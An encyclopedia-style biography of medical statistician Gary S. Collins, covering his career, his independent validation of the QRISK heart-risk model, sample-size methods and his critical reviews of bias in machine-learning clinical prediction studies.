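# Gary S. Collins: medical statistician and critic of clinical prediction and AI studies

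## Career, posts and collaborators

Gary S. Collins is a British medical statistician who studies how researchers build, test and report clinical prediction models. These are formulas or algorithms that combine facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now or will have a particular outcome later. Collins worked at the University of Oxford from 2006 to 2025, directed its Centre for Statistics in Medicine, and now holds a chair at the University of Birmingham. He led the group that wrote TRIPOD, a checklist of what papers on prediction models must report. In much of his other work, he checks published models, including those that use artificial intelligence, and points out their makers' mistakes.

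### What a prediction model does

QRISK, which British general practitioners use, is an everyday example of a clinical prediction model. The doctor enters a patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking habits and some other facts, and QRISK returns the probability that the patient will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. If the answer is 12%, the doctor and patient can discuss statins or quitting smoking. In a February talk, *Clinical prediction models*, Collins (2021) listed QRISK among the models that appear in guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatment. Others on his list estimate the ten-year risk of a hip fracture or the chance of dying in intensive care.

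Most of these models are built with regression, in which the analyst chooses the predictors and uses the data to estimate a weight for each. Machine learning methods, such as random forests and neural networks, learn patterns with less specification by the analyst. Collins argued in the talk that both kinds of model should usually produce a probability rather than a label. A program that sorts patients into "disease" and "no disease" at a cut-off of 50% puts a person with a 2% probability of disease in the same group as a person with a 45% probability, though a doctor would want to treat them quite differently.

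Statisticians judge the probabilities in two ways, by discrimination and by calibration. Discrimination is how well a model gives higher risks to people who have the outcome than to people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or c statistic, which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly picked patient who had the outcome than to a randomly picked patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk will have the outcome.

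A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose a heart model's risk estimates are all twice as high as they should be. The model still ranks patients in the right order, so the AUC doesn't change. But a patient whose true risk is 6% is told it is 12%, and if the doctor offers statins at 10%, that patient is prescribed them because of the error.

Overfitting occurs when a model fits chance patterns in one dataset, so that it predicts worse in new patients. Small datasets make this more likely. One of the papers Collins showed his audience in 2021 presented a model for predicting death from covid-19 based on 279 patients, of whom seven died, which is very few for learning what distinguishes patients who die from those who survive. Researchers check for overfitting through external validation, which measures how well the finished model predicts in patients whose data were not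 used to build it. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design or analysis have distorted its results. A model from a study at high risk of bias might still predict well, but the study gives little reason to think so.

### From Exeter to Birmingham

Collins took a degree in mathematical methods for information technology at Nottingham Trent University in 1996. He received a doctorate in mathematical statistics from the University of Exeter in December 2000, according to the University of Birmingham's *Gary Collins*. His doctorate was on the multivariate analysis of data from flow cytometry, a technique that passes particles one at a time through a beam of light and takes several measurements of each.

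In *Nonparametric discriminant analysis of phytoplankton species using data from analytical flow cytometry*, Collins and Krzanowski (2002) tried to distinguish plankton species using flow cytometry measurements. Earlier methods had mostly assumed that the measurements followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), with disappointing results. Collins and Krzanowski instead estimated the shape of the distributions from the data, and compared the error rates of their methods with those of more conventional ones. One technique, which used wavelets, needed more computing power in all five dimensions than a workstation of the time had, so they first reduced the number of dimensions. They also allowed for the likelihood that a new sample would contain an aberrant group.

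This was classification, which Collins would later tell medical researchers to do less of. The two positions are consistent because a plankton cell already belongs to a species, while a patient with a 12% risk of heart disease has no true label yet. His later criticism of machine learning is also hard to attribute to a dislike of flexible methods in themselves, since he began his career by comparing them with conventional ones.

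In 2006 he joined the Centre for Statistics in Medicine at Oxford, which the statistician Doug Altman had founded in 1995. The CER Master's *COLLINS, Gary (Prof.)*, a teaching profile from his years as an associate professor, lists him as the Centre's deputy director and head of prognosis methodology. At the time he was also running a Medical Research Council grant on the statistics of prediction models, particularly their validation. Oxford made him Professor of Medical Statistics in 2016.

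Altman stepped down as director of the Centre for Statistics in Medicine in 2017, the same year it merged with the Oxford Clinical Trials Research Unit. Sallie Lamb, a physiotherapist turned trialist, led the merged body until 2019. Collins became interim director in October 2019, according to the Centre's *History of CSM*. His department was calling him Director by March 2024, and he still used that title on slides dated 21 March 2025. Under him the Centre had about 70 staff, including statisticians, epidemiologists and systematic review specialists.

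Collins took on two other roles while at Oxford and kept both when he left. In 2018 he became head of the UK work of the EQUATOR Network, an international body that collects and promotes reporting guidelines for health research. In April 2024 the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of health research in England, made him a Senior Investigator for four years. According to NDORMS, the Oxford department to which the Centre belongs, the title comes with £20,000 a year to support research, so its value is mostly prestige. In the NDORMS announcement, Collins described his work as improving the design, analysis and transparent reporting of health research.

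Collins moved to Birmingham in 2025 as Professor of Medical Statistics and holder of a 125th Anniversary Chair. He remains an honorary professor at Oxford, which may be one reason some descriptions still place him there. The University of Birmingham's *Professor Gary S. Collins* lists his main current activity as evaluating prediction models, with a particular interest in fairness.

### Moons, Riley and Altman

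Collins rarely publishes alone and often works with the same few people. Karel (Carl) Moons is a clinical epidemiologist at the University Medical Center in Utrecht. He set up the TRIPOD group with Collins, Altman and Hans Reitsma, a Utrecht colleague. NDORMS's *Gary Collins* includes two papers with Moons as first author among its key publications: the long explanatory paper that accompanied TRIPOD in 2015, and CHARMS, a 2014 checklist of what to extract from each study when reviewing prediction studies. Moons is also second author, after Collins, of TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update. His work with Collins has largely been on tools for reporting or appraising studies.

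Richard Riley, a biostatistician also at Birmingham, has worked with Collins mainly on sample size, or how many patients a study needs before anyone should trust its model. In 2026 they published a general framework for the sample size needed to develop or update a model, and the third part of a series on the sample sizes needed for precise and fair predictions. Riley and Moons both worked with Collins on *Why are Machine Learning-based prediction models still unpopular in clinical practice?* (Riley, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), a contribution to a symposium on methods for evaluating models and tests.

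Altman, the senior of the two, was chief statistical adviser to the BMJ, the British medical journal, and contributed to dozens of reporting guidelines. The journal gave him a lifetime achievement award for this work in 2015. NDORMS's *Celebrating 20 years of excellence with Doug Altman and welcoming the future* describes his aim as improving how researchers conduct and report medical studies. Collins worked with him from 2006 until Altman's death in June 2018. According to Birmingham, Collins's interests grew during these years from the mathematics of prediction to include the quality of published research as a subject in itself.

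### Altman's complaint

The last slide of the 2021 talk was about Altman's 1994 editorial, *The scandal of poor medical research*. Altman wrote that most people would call a doctor unprofessional for using the wrong treatment, or for using the right one wrongly. He argued that they should likewise be appalled by researchers who use the wrong techniques, misinterpret their results, or report only some of them, because surveys of medical journals had found all of these things to be common. He listed unsuitable designs, small and unrepresentative samples, incorrect analysis and faulty interpretation.

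Altman blamed career pressure. Doctors had to publish to advance, whether or not they wanted to do research or knew how, "and nobody stops them". Few research ethics committees in Britain had a statistician, and many did not consider scientific quality their responsibility, so they approved studies from which nothing could be learned. Many journals used little or no statistical refereeing. Even where they did, it came too late, and Altman called it "a form of fire fighting". He preferred to have statisticians teach or join the research team from the start, much as manufacturers had learned to build quality in rather than discard faulty products. He called for "less research, better research, and research done for the right reasons", and said the first step was to stop judging people by how many papers they had published.

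Altman could cite surveys as evidence of the errors, but he supported his explanation, that career pressure produces them, with experience and good sense rather than data. Smith (2014), in *Medical research—still a scandal*, feared that matters had become worse in the twenty years since. Richard Smith was well placed to judge, having edited the BMJ when it printed the editorial, but he too was offering a judgement without measurements.

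In a talk subtitled "a field in crisis?", Collins gave counts of prediction models from published reviews: 363 for future cardiovascular disease, 263 in obstetrics and 111 for prostate cancer. He said most had never been validated and were not in use. A doctor estimating a patient's heart risk needs only one good model, so many of the 363 cardiovascular models may have mainly benefited the researchers who built them.

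For *The importance of transparency in predictive AI*, Collins (2025) searched for papers on cancer prediction models that used SEER, a registry that covers about 48% of the US population. He counted 298 from 2020, 577 from 2023 and 521 from 2024, or about ten a week in 2024. These counts do not show that the papers are bad, but they fit Altman's explanation, because a ready-made registry lets a researcher publish without recruiting a single patient. In 2021, Collins took some bleak comfort in the fact that so few models reach the clinic, which gives the poor ones little chance to do harm.

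### Editorial and advisory roles

The posts that Collins holds outside his university can be sorted by Altman's distinction between putting out fires and building quality in. His work at the BMJ is putting out fires, because the studies are finished by the time editors see them and it is too late to add patients. He has been a statistics editor there since 2010 and has sat on what the journal calls its "hanging committee", the meeting at which editors decide which papers to print. He therefore has a say in whether a flawed analysis appears in one of the most widely read medical journals, and in what its authors must correct first.

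As founding editor-in-chief of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, a journal in his own field, Collins has more room to shape what the journal asks for as well as what it rejects. The journal has also published methods papers by him and his collaborators, including the third part of the sample size series with Riley.

Collins is a former co-chair of the STRATOS initiative and remains on its steering group. STRATOS is an international group that writes guidance on how to design and analyse observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. Its guidance can reach researchers before they have collected any data, which is when Altman wanted statisticians involved, but nobody has to follow it. Collins also sits on the external advisory board for the Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines. The Center for Open Science, an American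 non-profit organisation, publishes these guidelines as standards that journals can adopt on matters such as sharing data and code. An adviser can influence the wording of a standard, but each journal decides whether to adopt it.

Funders and guideline writers have more direct power, and Collins has worked with both. From 2016 to 2020 he was on the board that commissions studies for the NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme, and he now serves on its committee for doctoral fellowships. A funder can turn down a badly designed study before it begins, which Altman's ethics committees mostly declined to do. Between 2011 and 2014 Collins was also the expert on risk prediction for two NICE guidelines, one on fractures from fragile bones and one on lowering blood fats to prevent heart disease. He later listed QRISK, a model he and Altman had already tested themselves, alongside the second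 guideline.

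## Testing prediction models on new patients

People who build a prediction model should not be the only ones to test it, because they choose the test patients and how to fill in missing data, and they can leave a disappointing result unpublished. A reader who sees only the final figures cannot tell whether any of this happened. An outsider who tests the finished model on other patients removes most of these doubts. Collins and Altman did this for QRISK at the request of the Department of Health.

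### The dispute over QRISK

Julia Hippisley-Cox and colleagues published QRISK in July 2007, using British general practice records from the QRESEARCH database to build it. At the time, NICE favoured the Framingham equations, which were based on data from 5,573 white residents of one American town, collected between 1968 and 1975. QRISK kept most of the Framingham risk factors and added others, such as family history and neighbourhood deprivation. After some criticism, the developers revised the model and tested it on THIN, a second database of general practice records, where it performed well.

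A group at the University of East Anglia then tried to repeat the test on THIN, could not reproduce the results, and sent its unpublished report to NICE. Other researchers could not settle the matter because the formula was not public, but its developers gave Collins and Altman full access to it. In *An independent external validation and evaluation of QRISK cardiovascular risk prediction*, Collins and Altman (2009) said that the East Anglia group could not reproduce the results because it had specified the model incorrectly.

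For their own comparison, Collins and Altman used the THIN records of 1.07 million people aged 35 to 74 from 274 practices in England and Wales. They left out anyone who already had cardiovascular disease or diabetes, or who was taking statins. They calculated each person's ten-year risk with QRISK and with Framingham, then compared the predictions with the recorded outcomes, which included 43,990 cardiovascular events. Half the patients had less than five years of follow-up, so they estimated the observed ten-year risk with the Kaplan-Meier method, which can use records that stop early.

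| | QRISK | Framingham (1991 equation) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, men | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| AUC, women | 0.789 | 0.761 |
| Mean predicted risk, men (observed: 9.87%) | 8.56% | 13.01% |
| Mean predicted risk, women (observed: 6.55%) | 5.89% | 7.19% |
| Men with a predicted risk of 20% or more | 10% | 20% |

QRISK discriminated slightly better than Framingham, but the larger difference was in calibration among men. Framingham overpredicted men's risk by 32%, while QRISK underpredicted it by 13%. Among women, both were off by 10%, in opposite directions. A newer Framingham equation from 2008 had an overall error of 4% for women, but only because its overprediction in younger women cancelled out its underprediction in older ones.

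Doctors at the time treated a risk of 20% as high. Switching from the 1991 Framingham equation to QRISK would have moved 70,765 people below that threshold and 14,245 above it. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the total, 85,010, as the number moved down. The observed risk was about 17% in those who moved down and between 23% and 26% in those who moved up, so on average QRISK classified both groups correctly.

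Missing data was the test's weak point. Only about a quarter of the patients had complete records, and about 70% had no measurement of HDL cholesterol, which the equations need. Collins and Altman filled the gaps with typical values for the patient's age and sex, taken from QRESEARCH. Morris, Petersen and colleagues replied in a letter to the BMJ, *Bespoke cohort studies needed* (2009), that it was too early for general practitioners to adopt QRISK. Filling gaps in this way assumes that, among people of the same age and sex, those without a cholesterol measurement are just like those with one. QRISK's own developers had acknowledged that this was wrong. Morris and colleagues wanted further tests in purpose-built studies with fuller records. They also objected to the deprivation index, which relied on the 2001 census and would soon be out of date, and suggested that separating former smokers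 from people who had never smoked might partly replace it.

Collins and Altman had already called complaints about missing data "misinformed and unfounded", but their figures give the critics some support. Men with complete records had a ten-year risk of 19.9%, against 5.0% for men with at least one gap. If the typical values used to fill the gaps came mostly from people whom doctors had reason to test, they were probably too high for everyone else and would have raised every equation's predictions. Some of Framingham's overprediction may therefore be an artefact, and QRISK's underprediction may be worse than it looked. The ranking of the equations is more reliable, because Collins and Altman entered the same values into all of them.

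They repeated the test on QRISK2, which added ethnicity. Among the 1.58 million patients in *An independent and external validation of QRISK2 cardiovascular disease risk score* (2010), QRISK2 did better than NICE's version of Framingham but only marginally better than the first QRISK. In *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (2012), Collins and Altman tested a 2011 update on two million patients. This update did distinguish former smokers from people who had never smoked. For some of the missing values, they now used multiple imputation, which fills in each one several times with different plausible values so that the results reflect the uncertainty. QRISK2 was well calibrated except in the tenth of patients at highest risk, while NICE's Framingham overpredicted men's risk by about five percentage points at every age.

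NICE withdrew its recommendation of Framingham in February 2010 without naming a replacement. It later recommended QRISK2 until May 2023, according to *Prioritising cardiovascular disease risk assessment to high risk individuals*.

### When the ranking is right and the risks are wrong

Few models get this much scrutiny, and researchers who do validate a model often assess its discrimination but not its calibration. Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, searched 119 core clinical journals for 2010 and found 78 studies that tested 120 models. Discrimination was assessed in 73% of the studies and calibration in only 32%. Nearly half of the datasets had fewer than 100 events, and 54% of the papers did not mention missing data. In one study, the researchers had no information on one of the predictors, so they entered zero for everybody.

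The average AUC was 0.78 when a model's developers took part in the test and 0.72 when only independent researchers did. Developers making their own models look better than they are would produce such a gap. But the two sets of studies tested different models on different patients, so bias may not explain all of the difference.

Researchers who report only the AUC can miss an error, like the doubled heart risks described earlier, that can affect many patients. Suppose 500 younger patients each have a 4% risk of a heart attack and 500 older patients each have a 16% risk. Of these, 20 younger and 80 older patients have one. Model A predicts the risks correctly, while Model B triples them to 12% and 48%. Both models have the same AUC, about 0.67, but Model B predicts 300 heart attacks when only 100 occur. A doctor who treats anyone with a predicted risk above 20% would treat all 500 older patients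 using Model B and nobody using Model A.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared 32 performance measures. They recommended that researchers report the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks in people with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit. Net benefit adds a point for each patient whom doctors treat correctly and subtracts a penalty for each one they treat needlessly. The penalty depends on the risk threshold for treatment. At a threshold of 20%, the odds are one to four, so four needless treatments cancel out one correct one. In the 2012 evaluation, using QRISK2 instead of Framingham at that threshold was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men without treating any more men unnecessarily.

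Researchers must divide patients into groups to check whether a model is fair, but a measure's overall value may not be an average of its values in those groups. In the example above, the AUC is 0.67 across all 1,000 patients but 0.5 within each age group, because each model gives everyone in a group the same risk. Statisticians call such a measure non-collapsible. Collins examines this problem with Matos, Van Calster, Riley and Dhiman in the 2026 preprint *Collapsibility of Performance Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*.

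### How many patients a model needs

External validation reveals overfitting only after researchers have built the model. To prevent overfitting, they need enough patients at the start. For years the usual guide was to have ten events for every variable. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to a 1996 paper. The rule does not account for how strongly the variables predict the outcome. Riley, Collins and four colleagues presented an alternative at a 2018 symposium in Utrecht, *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*.

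Their formula uses the idea of shrinkage. The predictions of an overfitted model are too extreme: in new patients, its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. Statisticians can correct this by multiplying the weights of the predictors by a number below 1, the shrinkage factor. The closer this factor is to 1, the less the model has overfitted. Researchers choose the factor they are willing to accept, usually 0.9, and calculate how many people they need to achieve it:

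n = P / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of people and S is the shrinkage factor. P is the number of predictor parameters that the researchers consider before they drop any; a yes-or-no predictor counts as one and a predictor with three categories as two. R² is the Cox-Snell R² that they expect the model to have after allowing for overfitting, and it measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains. For a yes-or-no outcome it cannot reach 1. If 10% of patients have the event, its maximum is about 0.48, so a value of 0.10 is about a fifth of the maximum.

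*Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* gives the formula in this form. With 19 parameters, an R² of 0.356 and S at 0.9, the formula gives 377.4, which rounds up to match the 378 in a worked example from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*.

A study with 20 parameters, in which 10% of patients have the event and S is again 0.9, needs about 1,700 people if R² is 0.10. It needs about 3,500 if R² is 0.05, because weak predictors are harder to tell apart from chance patterns. The old rule requires 200 events, and so 2,000 people, in both cases, which is slightly too many in the first and far too few in the second. Researchers who cannot guess R² may assume 15% of its maximum. Here that gives an R² of about 0.07, which requires about 2,400 people.

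Riley's method has two further criteria. One limits how much the model's apparent fit exaggerates its true fit, and the other ensures that the study can estimate the average risk precisely. Researchers should use the largest sample size required by any of the three criteria. In the case with 19 parameters, the limit on exaggerated fit raises the requirement from 378 people to 488.

In *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (2025), Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, including Collins and Riley, calculated that researchers would need 21,586 people to develop a model for a lung cancer that affects 5% of people, given 49 parameters and an expected AUC of only 0.68. Requiring ten events per parameter would have given a sample size of 9,800.

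The group then checked 36 machine learning studies in oncology from December 2022. Only one had justified its sample size. Seventeen gave enough detail to calculate the minimum sample size, and five of those had reached it. The median shortfall was 302 patients with the event. This is a small sample from a single month, but the true shortfall is probably larger, because the minimum was for regression and machine learning methods usually need more data. The calculation also relied on the studies' reported performance, which may have been too optimistic.

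In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) replaced the single formula with a simulation that works for any method, including machine learning. Researchers first simulate a large population like the one in which doctors will use the model. They draw a dataset of the planned size from it, build a model as planned, and measure its performance in the whole population. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions they can see how often the model would be good enough, and if that is not often enough, they try a larger dataset. A formula can only target adequate performance on average, and half the models might fall below that average. Shamsutdinova and colleagues point out that the simulation needs more computing and relies on simulated data that may not resemble real patients.

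The simulation can also account for missing data, which the formula ignores. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, found that in some scenarios researchers needed twice the usual minimum sample size to make up for missing values. THIN was missing enough data to make this a practical concern.

### Whether any model is ever validated

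SEER, the American cancer registry, gives researchers plenty of patients, but they often have no reason to think these are the right ones. Tsegaye, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology*, with Collins as senior author, examined 436 studies from 2023 that had built models on SEER data. In 94% of them the first author worked in China. Only 3% of those Chinese studies named the country in which doctors were supposed to use the model, and 22% tested it on Chinese patients. Of all the studies, 87% did not discuss whether SEER was suitable. The reviewers concluded that many of the papers looked like formulaic research meant to fill out a CV. They could not observe motives, but it is hard to see how a model was meant to help its users when the study does not say who they are.

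A good result in one hospital guarantees little about how a prediction model will perform in another, or in the same hospital ten years later, because patients and the ways staff measure things differ between hospitals and change over time. For this reason, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) object to calling a model validated after one good result in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Framingham, with its American data from around 1970, is an example of the problem. The objection also limits what Collins and Altman showed about QRISK, since QRESEARCH and THIN both hold the records of British general practices from roughly the same period.

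Collins mostly agrees. He and Altman wrote in 2009 that validation was "merely quantifying and judging how useful (or not) the model is", and in 2012 that every update needed continual evaluation. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) criticised the word "validation" as ill defined and too easily mistaken for approval. On this view, an external validation is useful but has to be repeated, like a blood pressure reading. This answers the objection as far as average performance goes, though it leaves hospitals with a lot of testing to do.

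Predictions for individual patients are a harder problem. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in the random sample of 400 patients used for training, a typical patient's estimates spread over 22 percentage points, even though the sample was larger than the minimum of 359 from Riley's method. With samples of 10,000, the spread fell to 4 points. But when the researchers also varied the modelling method, the definitions of the predictors and the hospital that supplied the data, the spread was 39 points even with 10,000 patients. The average AUC stayed above 0.9 throughout.

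The larger samples were synthetic, and some of the variation came from methods that a careful statistician would avoid. Even so, two teams could each follow Riley's advice, do well in an external validation, and give the same woman very different risk estimates. Such models can still improve decisions across a whole group of patients, and Barreñada and colleagues think doctors can keep using them but should tell each patient how uncertain her own estimate is.

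## How he came to examine AI studies

As machine learning spread through medical research in the 2010s, many researchers claimed that it predicted better than regression and handled large numbers of predictors better. Collins examined these claims much as he had examined those made for QRISK. With various co-authors, he looked at how many patients the researchers had, how they had tested their models and whether they had checked calibration.

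### Machine learning against regression

Evangelia Christodoulou of KU Leuven in Belgium led a review that directly tested whether machine learning outperforms logistic regression, the standard form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, searched for papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that compared the two on the same clinical problem. Of 927 papers, 71 qualified. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 possible predictors and eight events per predictor. The most common machine learning methods were classification trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

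Researchers can easily make such a comparison unfair without meaning to. Suppose a hospital team wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days, and expects a random forest to do best. The team uses each patient's exact age in the forest but only whether the patient is over 65 in the regression, which therefore can't distinguish a 66-year-old from a 90-year-old by age. It also includes all the blood tests in the forest but only a handful in the regression. The team then tries 50 settings for the forest and reports whichever does best on the test patients. Those patients no longer provide an independent test, because the team has used them to choose the settings.

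Christodoulou and colleagues looked for five signs of bias. One was a flawed or unclear validation procedure. The other four were differences in how researchers treated the two methods: whether they used the data to select variables beforehand, how they handled continuous variables such as age, which predictors they considered, and whether they corrected for an "imbalanced" outcome.

An outcome is imbalanced when far more or far fewer than half of the patients have it. Some researchers respond by discarding patients from the larger group. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and the researchers discard 800 of the other 900, half of the remaining patients have it. A model built on them will predict an average risk of about 50% when the true figure is 10%. Christodoulou and colleagues called this unacceptable for predicting clinical risk.

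They found 282 comparisons with usable AUCs, and rated a comparison as low risk only if all five signs were clearly absent.

| Comparisons | Number | Average difference in logit(AUC), machine learning minus regression | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

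The logit of the AUC is ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The reviewers used it because the AUC cannot go above 1, which makes differences near the top of the scale hard to compare with those lower down. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, a logit difference of 0.34 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81 for machine learning. That would be a substantial gain, but on average it appeared only in the comparisons at high risk of bias.

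This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that unfair comparisons produced the apparent advantage. The fair and unfair comparisons mostly came from different studies with different patients, so something else about those studies might explain the gap. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledged that they had not investigated what caused the differences, and said researchers should do so by trying different scenarios on the same datasets.

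The title also overstates the result. If regression again has an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for the fair comparisons runs from about 0.71 to 0.78 for machine learning. That range includes an average gain as large as QRISK's over Framingham, which was just under 0.03. The paper's conclusion that there was "no evidence of superior performance" is more accurate.

Only seven of the 71 studies investigated whether a predictor's effect in the regression was nonlinear, as when risk climbs faster at older ages. Sixty-three did not mention interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on another. Machine learning methods find such patterns more or less automatically, while an analyst using regression has to add them. The five signs did not cover this, so even in a fair comparison, regression may have matched machine learning while performing below its best. Machine learning may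 also have performed below its best, since for the most common methods at least half of the studies did not make clear how the researchers had chosen the settings.

Of the 71 studies, 79% did not address calibration, and only one measured clinical utility. The review therefore could not establish which approach gave patients more accurate risk estimates.

### Deep learning against doctors

In April 2019 Collins and his Utrecht colleague Moons took their concerns to a general medical audience in a comment for *The Lancet*, *Reporting of artificial intelligence prediction models*. Collins and Moons (2019) argued that excitement about machine learning was understandable but should not override the need for robust scientific evaluation. They said researchers who used it should follow existing reporting guidance, and they announced a version of TRIPOD specific to machine learning. A reader who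 doubts the Leuven review can still accept this argument, because doctors need evidence about a method whether it is better or worse.

The Leuven group had excluded models that make predictions from individual images, the area where deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had attracted the most attention. Collins helped to fill that gap the following year with *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2020), which examined studies comparing deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. Of the 81 studies that were not randomised trials, only nine were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the test before collecting the data, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. These 81 studies compared the algorithm with a median of four experts.

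In 61 of the 81 abstracts, the researchers reported that AI was at least as good as the doctors. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the studies, or 72%, to be at high risk of bias. When an algorithm is compared with four doctors, one unusually poor reader can make it look impressive, and reading a set of old scans is not quite the same job as seeing a patient. Most of the studies were therefore poor evidence for claims about replacing or matching doctors in a clinic, though this doesn't mean that the algorithms were bad at reading images.

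### Covid-19 and the 2021 review

Covid-19 gave people who build prediction models an urgent problem and a large audience. In his 2021 talk, Collins described the pandemic as a chance for them to take "centre(ish) stage" and asked whether they had missed it. By then he was working on a living review of covid-19 models, updated as new studies appeared. The update of 1 July 2020 covered 169 studies and 232 models. Of the models, 118 were for diagnosing the disease, 107 were for predicting what would happen to patients, and seven were risk scores. The reviewers rated 226 models at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk.

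These models used a mixture of methods, so the result is not specific to AI. Many of the errors had nothing to do with the choice of algorithm. Some researchers excluded patients who had not yet had the outcome when the study ended. In a study of deaths in hospital, this would remove people who were still on the ward and make the proportion of deaths too high. Others had no covid-19 patients and used admissions for other severe respiratory disease instead.

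Some studies used predictors that were also part of the definition of the outcome. If researchers define severe covid-19 partly by low blood oxygen and then use blood oxygen to predict it, their model will look excellent because one of its inputs is part of what it predicts. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 for diagnostic models and from 0.54 to 0.99 for models of patients' later outcomes. Few researchers assessed calibration, and those who did often used incorrect methods.

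Reviews of models were not always done better than the models themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Detection in Medical Imaging*, a review of reviews on the subject, rated their overall quality as "critically low".

Collins joined Moons, Riley and others in a wider review of machine learning, covering all medical specialties. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) started from 24,814 articles published in 2018 and 2019. The reviewers screened a random sample of about a tenth, which left 152 studies with 1,429 newly developed models in total. They used PROBAST, a tool with questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, to assess one model from each study, usually the one its authors recommended.

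Only 19 of the 152 studies included an external validation. The reviewers assessed these validations separately, making 171 assessments in all, and rated 148 (87%) at high risk of bias. The risk came mostly from the analysis, where 84% of the newly developed models were at high risk, compared with 24% for the choice of participants and 9% for the predictors. The researchers had too few events in 56% of cases, handled missing data badly in 41%, and failed to check properly for overfitting in 39%. About three quarters had used a suitable source of data, so many could have produced a better study from the same records, though not those who had too few patients.

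PROBAST has a strict rule that a high risk in any one of its four areas makes the whole study high risk, so the 87% includes studies with one serious flaw as well as studies with many. However, the reviewers were probably lenient on sample size, because they counted a study as too small only if it had fewer than ten events per predictor, an old minimum that is often too low for machine learning.

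Andaur Navarro and colleagues also left out studies that used only regression, so their figures do not show that machine learning studies are worse than regression studies. Collins had spent years finding the same faults in regression studies, and the 2021 review shows that researchers had carried them over to machine learning.

### Advice from the 2021 talk

In his 2021 talk, Collins said that what counts as machine learning was an uninteresting question, and that no single approach was likely to be best everywhere. He objected more to how researchers used and compared the methods. He said they typically favour one method, and may know how to get the best from it while leaving the other on the software's default settings. He cited warnings about this going back to 1996.

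His first piece of advice was to predict risks instead of sorting patients into classes. He and his colleagues had looked at 62 machine learning studies in oncology from 2019, and found that 36 predicted a risk, 25 put patients into classes and one was unclear. Collins traced the supposed problem of imbalanced outcomes to sorting patients into classes. In a group where 16% have the disease, a model may label hardly anyone as "disease" if researchers apply that label only to patients with a risk above 50%. The researchers then conclude that the data need correcting, when they could have reported each person's risk.

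Collins also told his audience to be "very sceptical" of very high AUCs, particularly when one method scored much better than another. As the covid-19 models show, a reader who sees only an AUC of 0.99 cannot tell whether it comes from an easy problem, an outcome defined partly by the predictors, or test patients whom the researchers had already used to tune the model. A very high AUC is a reason to examine a study more closely, but is not enough by itself to reject it.

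His third concern was that outsiders often cannot get hold of the model. Researchers can print a regression as a list of weights, which anyone can use to calculate a patient's risk. A random forest may consist of hundreds of decision trees, too many to print in a journal. Companies may also want to keep a model secret to protect their invention or their profits. Collins asked his audience to imagine a paper that describes a model with excellent accuracy but neither presents the model nor puts it in a public repository. He wondered whether journals were "inadvertently" creating an opportunity for fraud, since nobody could discover that such a paper's results were false, or even that its model did not exist.

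He suggested three ways around the problem. Developers could put the model in a public repository, let other researchers obtain predictions for their own patients, or share the code under a non-disclosure agreement. The second and third options would let a company keep its model confidential and still have it tested independently, as the makers of QRISK had done, though the developer would still decide who did the testing. Five years later, Moons was still making a similar complaint. He co-authored *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026), which listed poor reporting and the lack of accessible software among the barriers that keep prediction models out of routine care.

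Collins ended the talk by warning that poor models were still appearing in large numbers, with no sign of a slowdown, and that the field was not learning enough from its mistakes. He also saw grounds for optimism. Interest in prediction had never been higher, and he concluded from this that researchers would "get it right more often (I hope)" and that patients would benefit. He was more positive in April 2024, when he told Medical Xpress (2024) that AI had "enormous potential" to improve health care, for example by diagnosing lung cancer earlier and finding people at increased risk of a heart attack. He added that deciding whether to adopt such tools depended on transparent reporting, because it allows others to find the errors.

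### Newer methods and randomised trials

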